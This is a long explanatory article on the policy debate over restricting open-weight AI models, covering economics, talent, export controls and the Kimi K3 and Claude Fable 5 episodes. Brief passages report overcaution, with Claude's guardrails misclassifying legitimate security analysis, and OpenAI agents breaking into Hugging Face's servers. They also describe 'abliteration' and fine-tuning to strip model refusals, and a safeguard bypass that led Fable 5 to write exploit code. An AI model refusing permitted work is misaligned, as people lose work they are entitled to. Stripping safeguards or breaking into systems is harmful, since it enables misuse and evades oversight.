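# Should governments restrict open-source AI? The arguments, and how the debate differs between the United States and the European Union

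## What are open models, and what would it mean to restrict them?

In the political debate, "open model" loosely means an artificial intelligence model that its developer publishes for anyone to download, run and change. The best-known AI products, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's flagship GPT models, are closed. They run on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and customers use them over the internet. Downloadable models come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, from Mistral in France and from Meta in the United States, and Google and OpenAI publish some as well. Hugging Face, the main website for publishing them, held more than three million public models by December 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

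Hardly anyone proposes restricting most of the three million models. Governments argue about frontier models, the most capable of their time, and about the open models that come close to them. Open models vary widely in size. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 paper by the Brussels researchers Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others.

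### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model is a very large calculation that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, a program runs the model on enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Whatever the model learns is stored in the weights. The code that runs the calculation is short by comparison and often already public, so anyone who has the weights has the model for most practical purposes. Training is also the expensive step, so a developer that publishes the weights gives away what it paid to produce.

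Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights. It costs far less than the original training because the model already has its general abilities and only needs adapting, for instance to a company's documents or a smaller language. The research group LMSYS described one such run in *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), published the day Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. Twelve hours of training raised the model's score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. LMSYS had prepared its software with Moonshot and the chip maker Nvidia, so an outside team would have needed longer, but it could use the same files.

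The maker of a closed model can see how people use it. Requests to Claude, for example, pass through Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic can refuse them or close the account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic did so with users whose activity "could support biological weapons development". An open model running on the user's own machine sends nothing back to its maker. This appeals to hospitals and banks because confidential data never leaves the building, but it also means the maker cannot notice misuse.

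The user can remove the safeguards too, meaning the training and filters that developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The download does not include filters that run on the developer's servers. It does include refusals trained into the weights, but a user can fine-tune them away or use "abliteration", a technique that finds the internal pattern behind refusals and deletes it. CBS News found that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. Looser safeguards also have legitimate uses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because Claude's guardrails misclassified its analysis as an attack.

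Nobody can take an open model away from people who have downloaded it. On 12 June 2026 a US export order obliged Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, Americans included. The Japanese technology site @IT (2026) recounts this in *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差*, citing a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which concludes that no one can switch off a model running on its user's own machine. This is also the main argument for restricting open models. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can patch or withdraw it the same day. The publisher of an open model can release a corrected version, but every copy of the old one keeps working. Özcan and colleagues describe this as "no undo button".

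Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The stronger model answers many questions, and the weaker one learns to imitate the answers. This does not require the stronger model's weights, so keeping a model closed does not prevent it, although the developer can watch for suspicious accounts. In September 2026, US security agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data extracted from Claude Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, Mozilla's report describes the claim as "asserted, and unshown". If the claim is right, other developers can copy some of a closed model's abilities even if nobody publishes its weights, and a rule about publication would not stop them.

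### Open weights and open source

Programmers largely agree that software is "open source" if the developer publishes the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. This definition fits AI models badly because their behaviour comes mostly from data and training, and very little from code that a person could read. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, published a separate one for AI on 28 October 2024. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that an open-source AI system must come with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it. The developer must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

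JD Supra's *Opening up about AI* lists what that last requirement involves: a complete description of all the data, a list of the public data and where to get it, and a list of the data that third parties can supply. Developers don't have to release the data itself. Some critics think they should, because nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, trainable only on open data, while proprietary developers used everything else. The definition has no legal force, and its future is still under discussion. The OSI's *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026) reports on the first of a series of meetings about it.

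Developers mostly fall short of even the OSI's definition. The September 2026 edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no obvious reason to understate their openness. Full release is possible, but rare. A Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code for a national model it trained on public supercomputers, but that model is far behind the frontier.

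The sixteen are usually called open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, though usually not the training data or the full training code. People who build on such a model can adapt it, but they cannot rebuild it or trace an odd behaviour back to the data that caused it. As the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out, decisions made upstream then become defaults downstream. The missing parts matter much less to someone worried about misuse, because the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model. Nearly everything that politicians call "open-source AI" in this debate is open-weight. A law that used the OSI's definition literally would miss all sixteen releases. The EU's AI Act has its own test, which considers the licence and the published parameters but not the training data.

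### An example: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company founded in 2023, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, while Washington was debating whether to keep Americans from using Chinese open models. For the eleven days in between, K3 was a closed model, available only through Moonshot's apps and paid service.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Only 104 billion are active at any one step, according to Moonshot AI's information page for the model, *Kimi K3*, because the model consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. In its announcement, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI conceded that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one is called the capability lag. Mozilla's estimate of this lag for open models in general was about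 4.4 months in September 2026.

According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), Moonshot released the weights along with a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run the model efficiently and to operate AI agents at scale. The information page lists no training data. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the European Open Source AI Index, an academic register of what developers disclose, found downloadable weights for K3's predecessor but no training code.

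Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone run, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge, with two conditions. A business that offers access to language models as a service, and whose corporate group has revenue of more than 20 million dollars in any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". A company that uses the model only internally is exempt from both conditions.

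The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compared this with Moonshot's 2025 licence, which had only the display rule, and noted that the company always writes "open weight", never "open source". Others are less careful. LMSYS called K3 an open-source model on release day, and CBS News wrote that Kimi can be both open weight and open source. K3 could hardly qualify as open source by the Open Source Initiative's standard, whatever Moonshot disclosed about its data. An earlier draft from the Initiative described the freedom to use a system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", and large hosting companies do have to ask.

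Running the model also takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot stores each of the 2.8 trillion weights in roughly half a byte, so the published files, with some overhead, come to 1.56 terabytes, all of which must fit in the processors' memory at once. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the setup guide for a popular program that runs language models, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and several eight-chip machines to serve real traffic. For Nvidia's older H200 chips, it recommends two servers of eight, because one server has only 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more.

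Although anyone can download K3, few can run it, so most people will reach it through a company that hosts it. On the first day, seven hosts offered it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Smaller open models need less hardware but are less capable. Mozilla's figures put the best open model that fits on one server about 10 points below the leader on a common capability index, and the best that fits on a single chip about 23 points below. A government that wanted to control the use of K3 could start with a limited number of data centres, but that would not help it control a model that runs on one chip in an office.

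### What a restriction could be

"Restricting open-source AI" can mean several things, and they fall on different people.

- A ban on publishing forbids developers to release the weights of models above some level of capability or of computing power used in training.
- A licence or test before release allows publication only after a regulator or an independent laboratory has checked the model for dangerous abilities, which is known as pre-release testing.
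- Limits on use or hosting leave publication alone and forbid certain people or companies, such as government staff or cloud providers, to run particular models.
- Liability rules let people whom a model has helped to harm sue its developer, who must then count that cost before publishing.
- Export control requires a government licence before weights go to foreigners, which for a file on a public website comes to nearly the same thing as a ban.
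- Compulsory disclosure obliges developers to hand over or publish documentation, test results or a summary of the training data, and does not in itself stop any release.

Governments can combine these or apply them only above a threshold. Under the scheme that Özcan and colleagues propose, for example, the more dangerous a model proves in testing, the less openly its developer may release it. Developers also write their own restrictions into licences, but these are hard to enforce once the model files are released. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

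Much of the debate confuses restrictions on publishing models with restrictions on using foreign ones. A rule on publishing applies only to developers within a government's jurisdiction. The United States could forbid an American company to release weights, but it could not forbid Moonshot to do so, and K3 would stay on the internet. A rule on using foreign models could keep American companies from using K3, but it would not stop an American laboratory from publishing a more capable model.

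The two rules also have different purposes. If the worry is criminal misuse of a powerful model, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. A publishing rule addresses that worry to the extent that no equivalent model is available from abroad. A rule on foreign models mostly addresses other worries, such as dependence on a rival country's technology, and criminals would ignore it. The first rule burdens domestic developers, while the second deprives domestic users of a cheap product. The argument that "a ban on open models" would hand the lead to China is reasonable against restricting American publishers but much weaker against restricting American customers of Chinese models.

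The legal tools also differ. *Kimi's Tightrope*, a post on the blog Interconnected, reports the view of Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, that courts might treat merely downloading open weights as a transfer of information, which the government may be unable to prohibit. Moonshot's new licence weakens that protection for the large hosts, because a hosting company that signs a contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with it. The Commerce Department can block transactions with "foreign adversary" companies on security grounds, or the government can put Moonshot on a sanctions list. The Entity List, by contrast, names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology, so it limits what Americans may send to Moonshot but does not by itself make K3 illegal to download.

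In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories acknowledged that the models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need tools as capable as those of their attackers. Their argument concerns the offence-defence balance, or whether wider access to a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Supporters of openness also argue that it spreads capability and talent, so a country that restricts it mainly harms itself. Anthropic did not sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the letter's view that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Supporters of restriction argue that nobody can undo the publication of a frontier model, and that slowing the spread of such models gives society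 time to prepare.

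## How does open release spread capability and talent?

The fullest recent case for open release is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind it, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the letter to the shock of Kimi K3's debut. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the list of signatories had grown to 235 by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later additions.

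The signatories expect AI to develop as software did. In the 1980s some programmers began sharing their code, despite the prevailing belief that companies had to guard it, and software of that kind now supports most of the internet. The signatories argue that American leadership in AI will depend more on how widely the technology spreads through factories, hospitals and classrooms than on who owns the best model. They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter contains no figures and cites no studies.

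### How a published model spreads

Anyone who downloads a model pays only for the computing to run it, not for its training. A firm can therefore use a small, cheap model for routine work such as sorting invoices and keep an expensive frontier model for the few tasks that need one. The signatories think AI will stay affordable only if firms work this way. In a Mozilla survey reported by Business Standard (2026), 30% of developers who chose open models gave lower cost as their main reason, and 28% gave privacy.

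Competition among hosts pushes the price down further. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, while 16 companies hosted the open model DeepSeek-V3. Claude Sonnet 4 had five outlets, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Weighted by use, prices averaged $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones (a token is a piece of text roughly as long as a word). Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak, at -0.23. A licence like K3's, which makes large hosts sign a separate agreement, may weaken this competition.

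Cheap open models may also force down the price of other models. DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024 at about one yuan per million tokens, roughly one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba then cut their own prices, according to an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang attributed the low price to a more efficient design. A closed model that was equally cheap to run might have started the same price war, so the episode is only partial evidence that openness lowers prices.

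Adaptation matters most to users whom the large companies have little reason to serve. According to Tech.eu, researchers in Lausanne built a medical model with the Red Cross and tuned it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines, and clinical trials are being prepared in Switzerland and Tanzania. Small groups do a lot of this work. Hugging Face (2026) found that models from individuals and from groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads on its site. Outsiders also write harnesses, the software around a model that turns it into a product. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) notes that a closed provider will build only a few harnesses for its own models, while anyone can build one for an open model. Brookings adds that a search-and-rescue drone needs a model that runs on board because it cannot wait for an answer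 from a distant data centre.

Control is the benefit the signatories stress most to business customers. A company that builds on a closed model depends on the supplier's prices, terms and continued willingness to sell, as customers of Claude Fable 5 learned from the June 2026 export order. A company that uses an open model can change hosts or run the model itself. This protection covers only the version it has already downloaded, because the developer may keep its next model closed, as OpenAI and Mistral did with some of theirs after starting out open.

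With a model's weights, outside researchers can inspect its internal calculations, retrain it, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same system, which a paid service does not offer. The signatories infer that openness may make AI safer, because more people can look for faults. The same access lets other people remove a model's refusals. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His objections concern safety, so the two sides mostly agree that open release has economic benefits, though the size of those benefits remains uncertain.

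### How much is openness worth?

Economists have studied ordinary open-source software for much longer than open models. The best-known figure comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School. According to The Decoder, they used one dataset of the open-source code inside companies' products and another of the code on companies' public websites. They estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that uses a package had to write its own version. Adding the $8.8 trillion to the roughly $3.4 trillion that companies worldwide spent on software in 2020, they concluded that companies would spend 3.5 times as much without open source.

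In practice, though, if a free package vanished, one firm would rebuild it and sell it to the rest. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, pointed out that Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou had estimated this case in an appendix at $177 million, which would barely change total spending. That figure looks too low, since it is smaller than their own estimate of what the rewriting would cost. The $8.8 trillion is best read as a ceiling, because it measures how much companies use open-source software and is a poor guide to what they would lose without it.

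A French policy change provides something closer to an experiment. In September 2012 Prime Minister Jean-Marc Ayrault signed Circulaire 5608, a cost-saving measure that told government departments to consider open-source software whenever they bought new technology or substantially revised old systems. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, treats the circular as a requirement, whereas FSFE, a European free-software association, describes it as guidelines and recommendations. Nagle counted the contributions that people in France made to open-source projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and compared the change after 2012 with the change in 20 other European countries. This difference-in-differences method assumes that, without the circular, contributions in France would have followed the same trend as in the other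 countries. As a check, Nagle also built a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of those countries. Before the circular, France averaged 20,656 contributions a month and synthetic France 20,659. Afterwards, France had more contributions than synthetic France.

The circular added about 600,000 contributions a year by Nagle's most cautious estimate, work that would have cost roughly $20 million annually to buy from paid programmers. Between 67 and 245 more people a month contributed for the first time. Italy had passed a very similar law a month before France, but officials largely ignored it, and Nagle found no measurable rise in Italian contributions. This makes it less likely that a general trend explains the French increase.

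Nagle's evidence on the wider economy, which supporters of openness would most like to rely on, is weaker. He estimated that the circular led to between 9% and 18% more new IT start-ups a year, or about 23 to 42 companies, and between 6.6% and 14% more people in IT jobs. The jobs figure implies 48 to 102 new jobs for each additional first-time contributor, which Nagle explains by saying that GitHub captures only a small part of the activity the circular set off. That may be so, but the Italian comparison covers only code contributions, so any other change in France after 2012 that encouraged start-ups or IT hiring could inflate these estimates. Nagle found no significant effect on companies' own use of open-source software when he simply compared France with other countries before and after the circular. He found an increase only when he estimated the effect through the extra contributions.

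### From software to models

These results apply only partly to AI models. The French effect worked through people who wrote code, often one line at a time, and nobody can edit a model's weights that way. People improve an open model by fine-tuning a copy, and the improvement usually stays in that copy. Users also have to pay to run a free model, because every answer uses expensive chips, whereas a spreadsheet program costs almost nothing to run.

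The French study also tested government demand for open software. It did not test a ban, and declining to restrict open models is not the same as promoting them. The software results apply more directly to the tools around the models, such as vLLM, which runs them, and PyTorch, which developers use to train them. These are ordinary open-source projects that hobbyists can contribute to. Restricting weights would not restrict their code, though fewer people would have a reason to work on vLLM if it had no capable open models to run.

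The most direct evidence on models themselves is Nagle and Yue's estimate of what customers would save by switching from closed to open models. On OpenRouter, closed models handled about 80% of the text and earned about 96% of the revenue, even though open models scored around 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science questions. For each closed model in each week of summer 2025, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on standard tests. Where one existed, switching would have saved customers a median of 70.6% of their spending. The economists applied that percentage to the whole 2025 market, which they estimated at $35.1 billion by projecting from a venture-capital firm's survey of technology managers, and got savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other ways of sizing the market and choosing the replacements gave between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

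The $24.8 billion is an estimate of savings that customers could have made but did not. Nagle and Yue accept that buyers may have had good reasons for paying more, such as the trouble of switching, trust in a brand or a reluctance to use foreign models, and their data cannot distinguish these reasons from ignorance of the alternatives. If the reasons were good, the true saving is smaller. Customers could also have made some of the saving by switching to cheaper closed models. OpenRouter carried less than 1% of the market, and the data leave out chatbot subscriptions and models that people run on their own machines. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which sponsored the Harvard study and signed the July letter. Mozilla's report repeats the $24.8 billion, so a news story that credits the figure to Mozilla is not reporting a second estimate.

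Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would have paid in 2025 if those models had not existed and they had bought the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Their estimate was between $350 million and $1.23 billion, or 1% to 3.5% of spending. For a government considering a restriction, this is more relevant than the paper's better-known figure because it is closer to what a sudden loss of open models would have cost their paying users that year. It leaves out fine-tuning, private use and any rise in closed models' prices once the competition had gone, all of which could be large. It is also probably out of date. According to Tech.eu, Mozilla put open models at roughly a third of OpenRouter's usage by late 2025, and some months later the most used model on the platform was an open one.

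Downloading a model also doesn't mean that a developer will use it in a finished product. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* covers a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those who used open models ran them in production, meaning in a finished service for real customers, compared with 63% for closed models. About 40% of all the developers therefore had an open model in production, and about 45% had a closed one.

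Developers complained about deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure costs, but seldom about the quality of the models. A closed provider handles these operational problems for its customers. Production rates for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while those for open models rose only from 53% to 57%, so money alone does not seem to solve the problem. A hosting company can take over much of the work, but the customer then gives up some of the independence that made the open model attractive.

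### Does openness spread talent?

The letter's signatories say open-source software gave generations of American engineers a shared foundation of knowledge to build on. For AI, the argument is that publishing models attracts good researchers to a laboratory, teaches people outside it, and helps some of them start companies. There is far less data on these effects than on prices.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face to model how developers decide how open to make their models and how application builders then choose among them. They found that the short-term benefits of openness to the developer were less than half the immediate costs. Developers who publish anyway must expect a later return, which could include better recruits.

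In the 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that researchers get a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and that publishing earns a company respect and makes it culturally attractive. He also argued that a closed model gives only temporary protection because rivals catch up, so the company's lasting advantage is a team that learns as it works. This is a founder's account of a recruiting strategy, and Liang gave other explanations too. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* quotes him saying that what attracts the best people is "obviously" the chance to solve the world's hardest problems.

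DeepSeek offered recruits more than the chance to publish. Liang's hedge fund owned 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which few Chinese start-ups could match. Leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, describe researchers who rarely work overtime and spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves. A closed laboratory with the same chips and working hours might have hired the same people.

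It is easier to argue that open release trains outsiders, though what they learn is limited. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can learn to run, test and fine-tune it, but the weights do not show how Moonshot chose its data, what failed along the way, or how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips. Brookings considers open-weight models important for teaching the next generation of researchers, but acknowledges that the methods behind the weights stay private. Outsiders can learn more from the few full releases, such as the Swiss national model.

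Technical papers also spread capability. The interviewer reported that DeepSeek's V2 used a new design that cut one part of the model's memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual level. DeepSeek published the design, so any rival could study it. Liang said that technology has no secrets, but that replication takes time and money. According to the interviewer, most Chinese companies before V2 had copied the design of Meta's open Llama models. Liang said that everyone on the V2 team had trained in China and none had returned from abroad. This suggests that published work helped a new group of researchers reach the frontier, although no one can say how much they learned from weights and how much from papers and university courses.

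A ban on publishing weights could leave developers free to publish papers, so much of the teaching would continue. But outsiders would lose practice on a capable model, and that practice may be becoming more valuable. Tech.eu reports Mozilla's view that more of the gains in capability now come from further training after the main run, which small teams can do if someone else supplies the weights. The twelve-hour run on K3 that LMSYS described is an example.

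Mistral is the usual example of a company founded by people from an open laboratory. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix worked on Llama at Meta before they founded Mistral in Paris, and Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* reports that Mistral has recruited five of the original Llama paper's authors. Only three of that paper's 14 authors were still at Meta, according to a Business Insider count cited in TechRepublic's *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* Meta had also lost people who worked on OPT, its previous open model. The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products* cites an earlier Wall Street Journal finding that eight of the OPT paper's 19 authors had left.

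So publishing did not keep Meta's researchers at Meta. It may have made them easier to poach, since rivals could see from the paper who had built the model. Their departure helped spread talent, even if Meta lost out. But Lample and Lacroix learned to train large models by working at Meta, and downloading Llama would not have taught them the same things. People also leave closed laboratories to start rivals. Jack Clark, for example, was OpenAI's policy director before co-founding Anthropic. Crediting openness with Mistral would require evidence that researchers leave open laboratories more often than closed ones, or raise money more easily when they do, and a count of departures from Meta alone cannot provide it.

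## Does a country that restricts open models disadvantage itself?

A government could decide to give up some of the economic benefits of open release for the sake of safety. Supporters of openness answer that this would achieve little, because people would get their models from abroad instead. Brookings warned in an August 2026 commentary that American rules penalising open-weight systems would cede global leadership in them to other countries.

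1. A restriction binds developers at home and leaves foreign ones free. It costs the country something only if a domestic developer would otherwise have published a competitive model.
2. People who would have used that model turn to a foreign open one. For this to happen, a foreign model of similar quality must exist, people must be free to use it, and no closed domestic model must suit them as well.
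3. Influence over technical standards, and eventually revenue, go to the country whose models people use. This requires a lasting tie between user and developer, because a file that anyone can copy earns its maker nothing.

Neither the United States nor the European Union has banned the publication of capable models, so nobody has observed the whole sequence, but three episodes test parts of it.

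### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it, because officials wanted American intelligence agencies to be able to keep reading foreign communications. Companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but for foreign customers the government readily approved only mass-market products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all, and each additional bit doubles the number. Under these rules, Netscape shipped its browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and 40-bit encryption for most of the world.

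Industry predicted that foreign rivals would take the market. In the mid-1990s the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of American computer companies, warned that the controls could cost up to $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000.

Foreign suppliers of encryption did appear. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products, 167 of them using strong algorithms, from 35 countries outside the United States. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, wrote much of the free library that became OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites later used to secure their traffic. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary to sell products it could not export from the United States.

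American sales did not collapse as predicted. American companies still dominated browsers and operating systems at the end of the decade, because most foreign customers accepted weaker encryption in a product they wanted for other reasons. Losses might have come later if the government had not relaxed the controls.

The United States loosened its export controls on encryption for several reasons. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they agreed to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys, but few customers wanted this. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Online shops and banks needed stronger encryption, and foreign companies were selling it. More than half the House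 of Representatives co-sponsored a bill to lift the controls, while courts were considering whether the Constitution protects code as speech. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a review.

The controls also harmed Americans in a way the industry had not forecast. Many websites kept supporting the weak export-grade encryption long after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

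The encryption precedent supports the claim that foreign suppliers will fill a gap, but gives much less support to the claim that market leadership will move with them. A skilled programmer could write an encryption library from published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, so few countries can supply a substitute. But one already exists, and a company that could not get an American open model could download Kimi K3 the same day.

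### The June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

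The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied foreign customers an ability they could have obtained by downloading a Chinese company's model.

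On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce.

Fable is a closed model, so the directive did not restrict open release. But it shows how customers react when their supplier's government withdraws a leading product overnight, which is the situation in the second step of the argument. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that analysts predicted a boost for Chinese open models and that shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai rose by more than 30% in a day.

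The best available test is *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blogger's tally by vendor of the tokens that customers sent through OpenRouter. The table gives the weekly shares, and the last row combines the Chinese vendors.

| Share of tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
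| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese vendors | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The blogger concluded that Z.ai had taken most of the share that Anthropic lost. But the Chinese vendors' combined share did not rise after the ban and ended the month slightly lower, which suggests that much of Z.ai's growth came from customers of other Chinese companies. Z.ai also released a new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the order, at a tenth of Fable's price, and would probably have gained users even without the ban. Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was 5.63 trillion tokens, 5% less than in the week of Fable's launch but about a trillion more than in the week before the launch.

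The tally undercounts some Chinese companies. It gives Z.ai no traffic in early June, although its own daily figures put the company's older model at about 63 billion tokens a day, or between 1% and 2% of the total. It also leaves almost no share in those weeks for Alibaba or Moonshot, both of which have many users on the platform. Neither problem hides an obvious surge towards Chinese models. Developers on OpenRouter can change models by editing a line of code, so a surge should have shown up there first. Gordon noted that Chinese companies made the four most used models on the platform in the week before the order took full effect, so any later headline about Chinese dominance partly describes a lead that already existed.

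The effect was small partly because foreign customers had other American options. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, that few European companies needed the best model, and that the short-term economic cost would be modest. Nineteen days is also too short for a company to rebuild its products around a different supplier.

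The damage to trust may matter more, though nobody has measured it. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality, and that foreign governments would now reconsider which companies to work with. European politicians renewed their calls for technological sovereignty. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the controls. Traffic figures from June 2026 would not capture later effects, such as a government or bank deciding in 2027 to build on open models because of this episode.

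### China's lead in open models

Chinese companies now lead in open models by every common measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. In February 2026, 70% of newly uploaded fine-tuned models were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Lambert and Brand had a reason to stress the gap, since they used an earlier version of these data to argue for more American open models, but others have found the same thing.

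*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces Hugging Face downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds up to August 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cites the paper's figures for downloads of popular new models, which give China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%. The gap then widened. According to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, Hugging Face's August report counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

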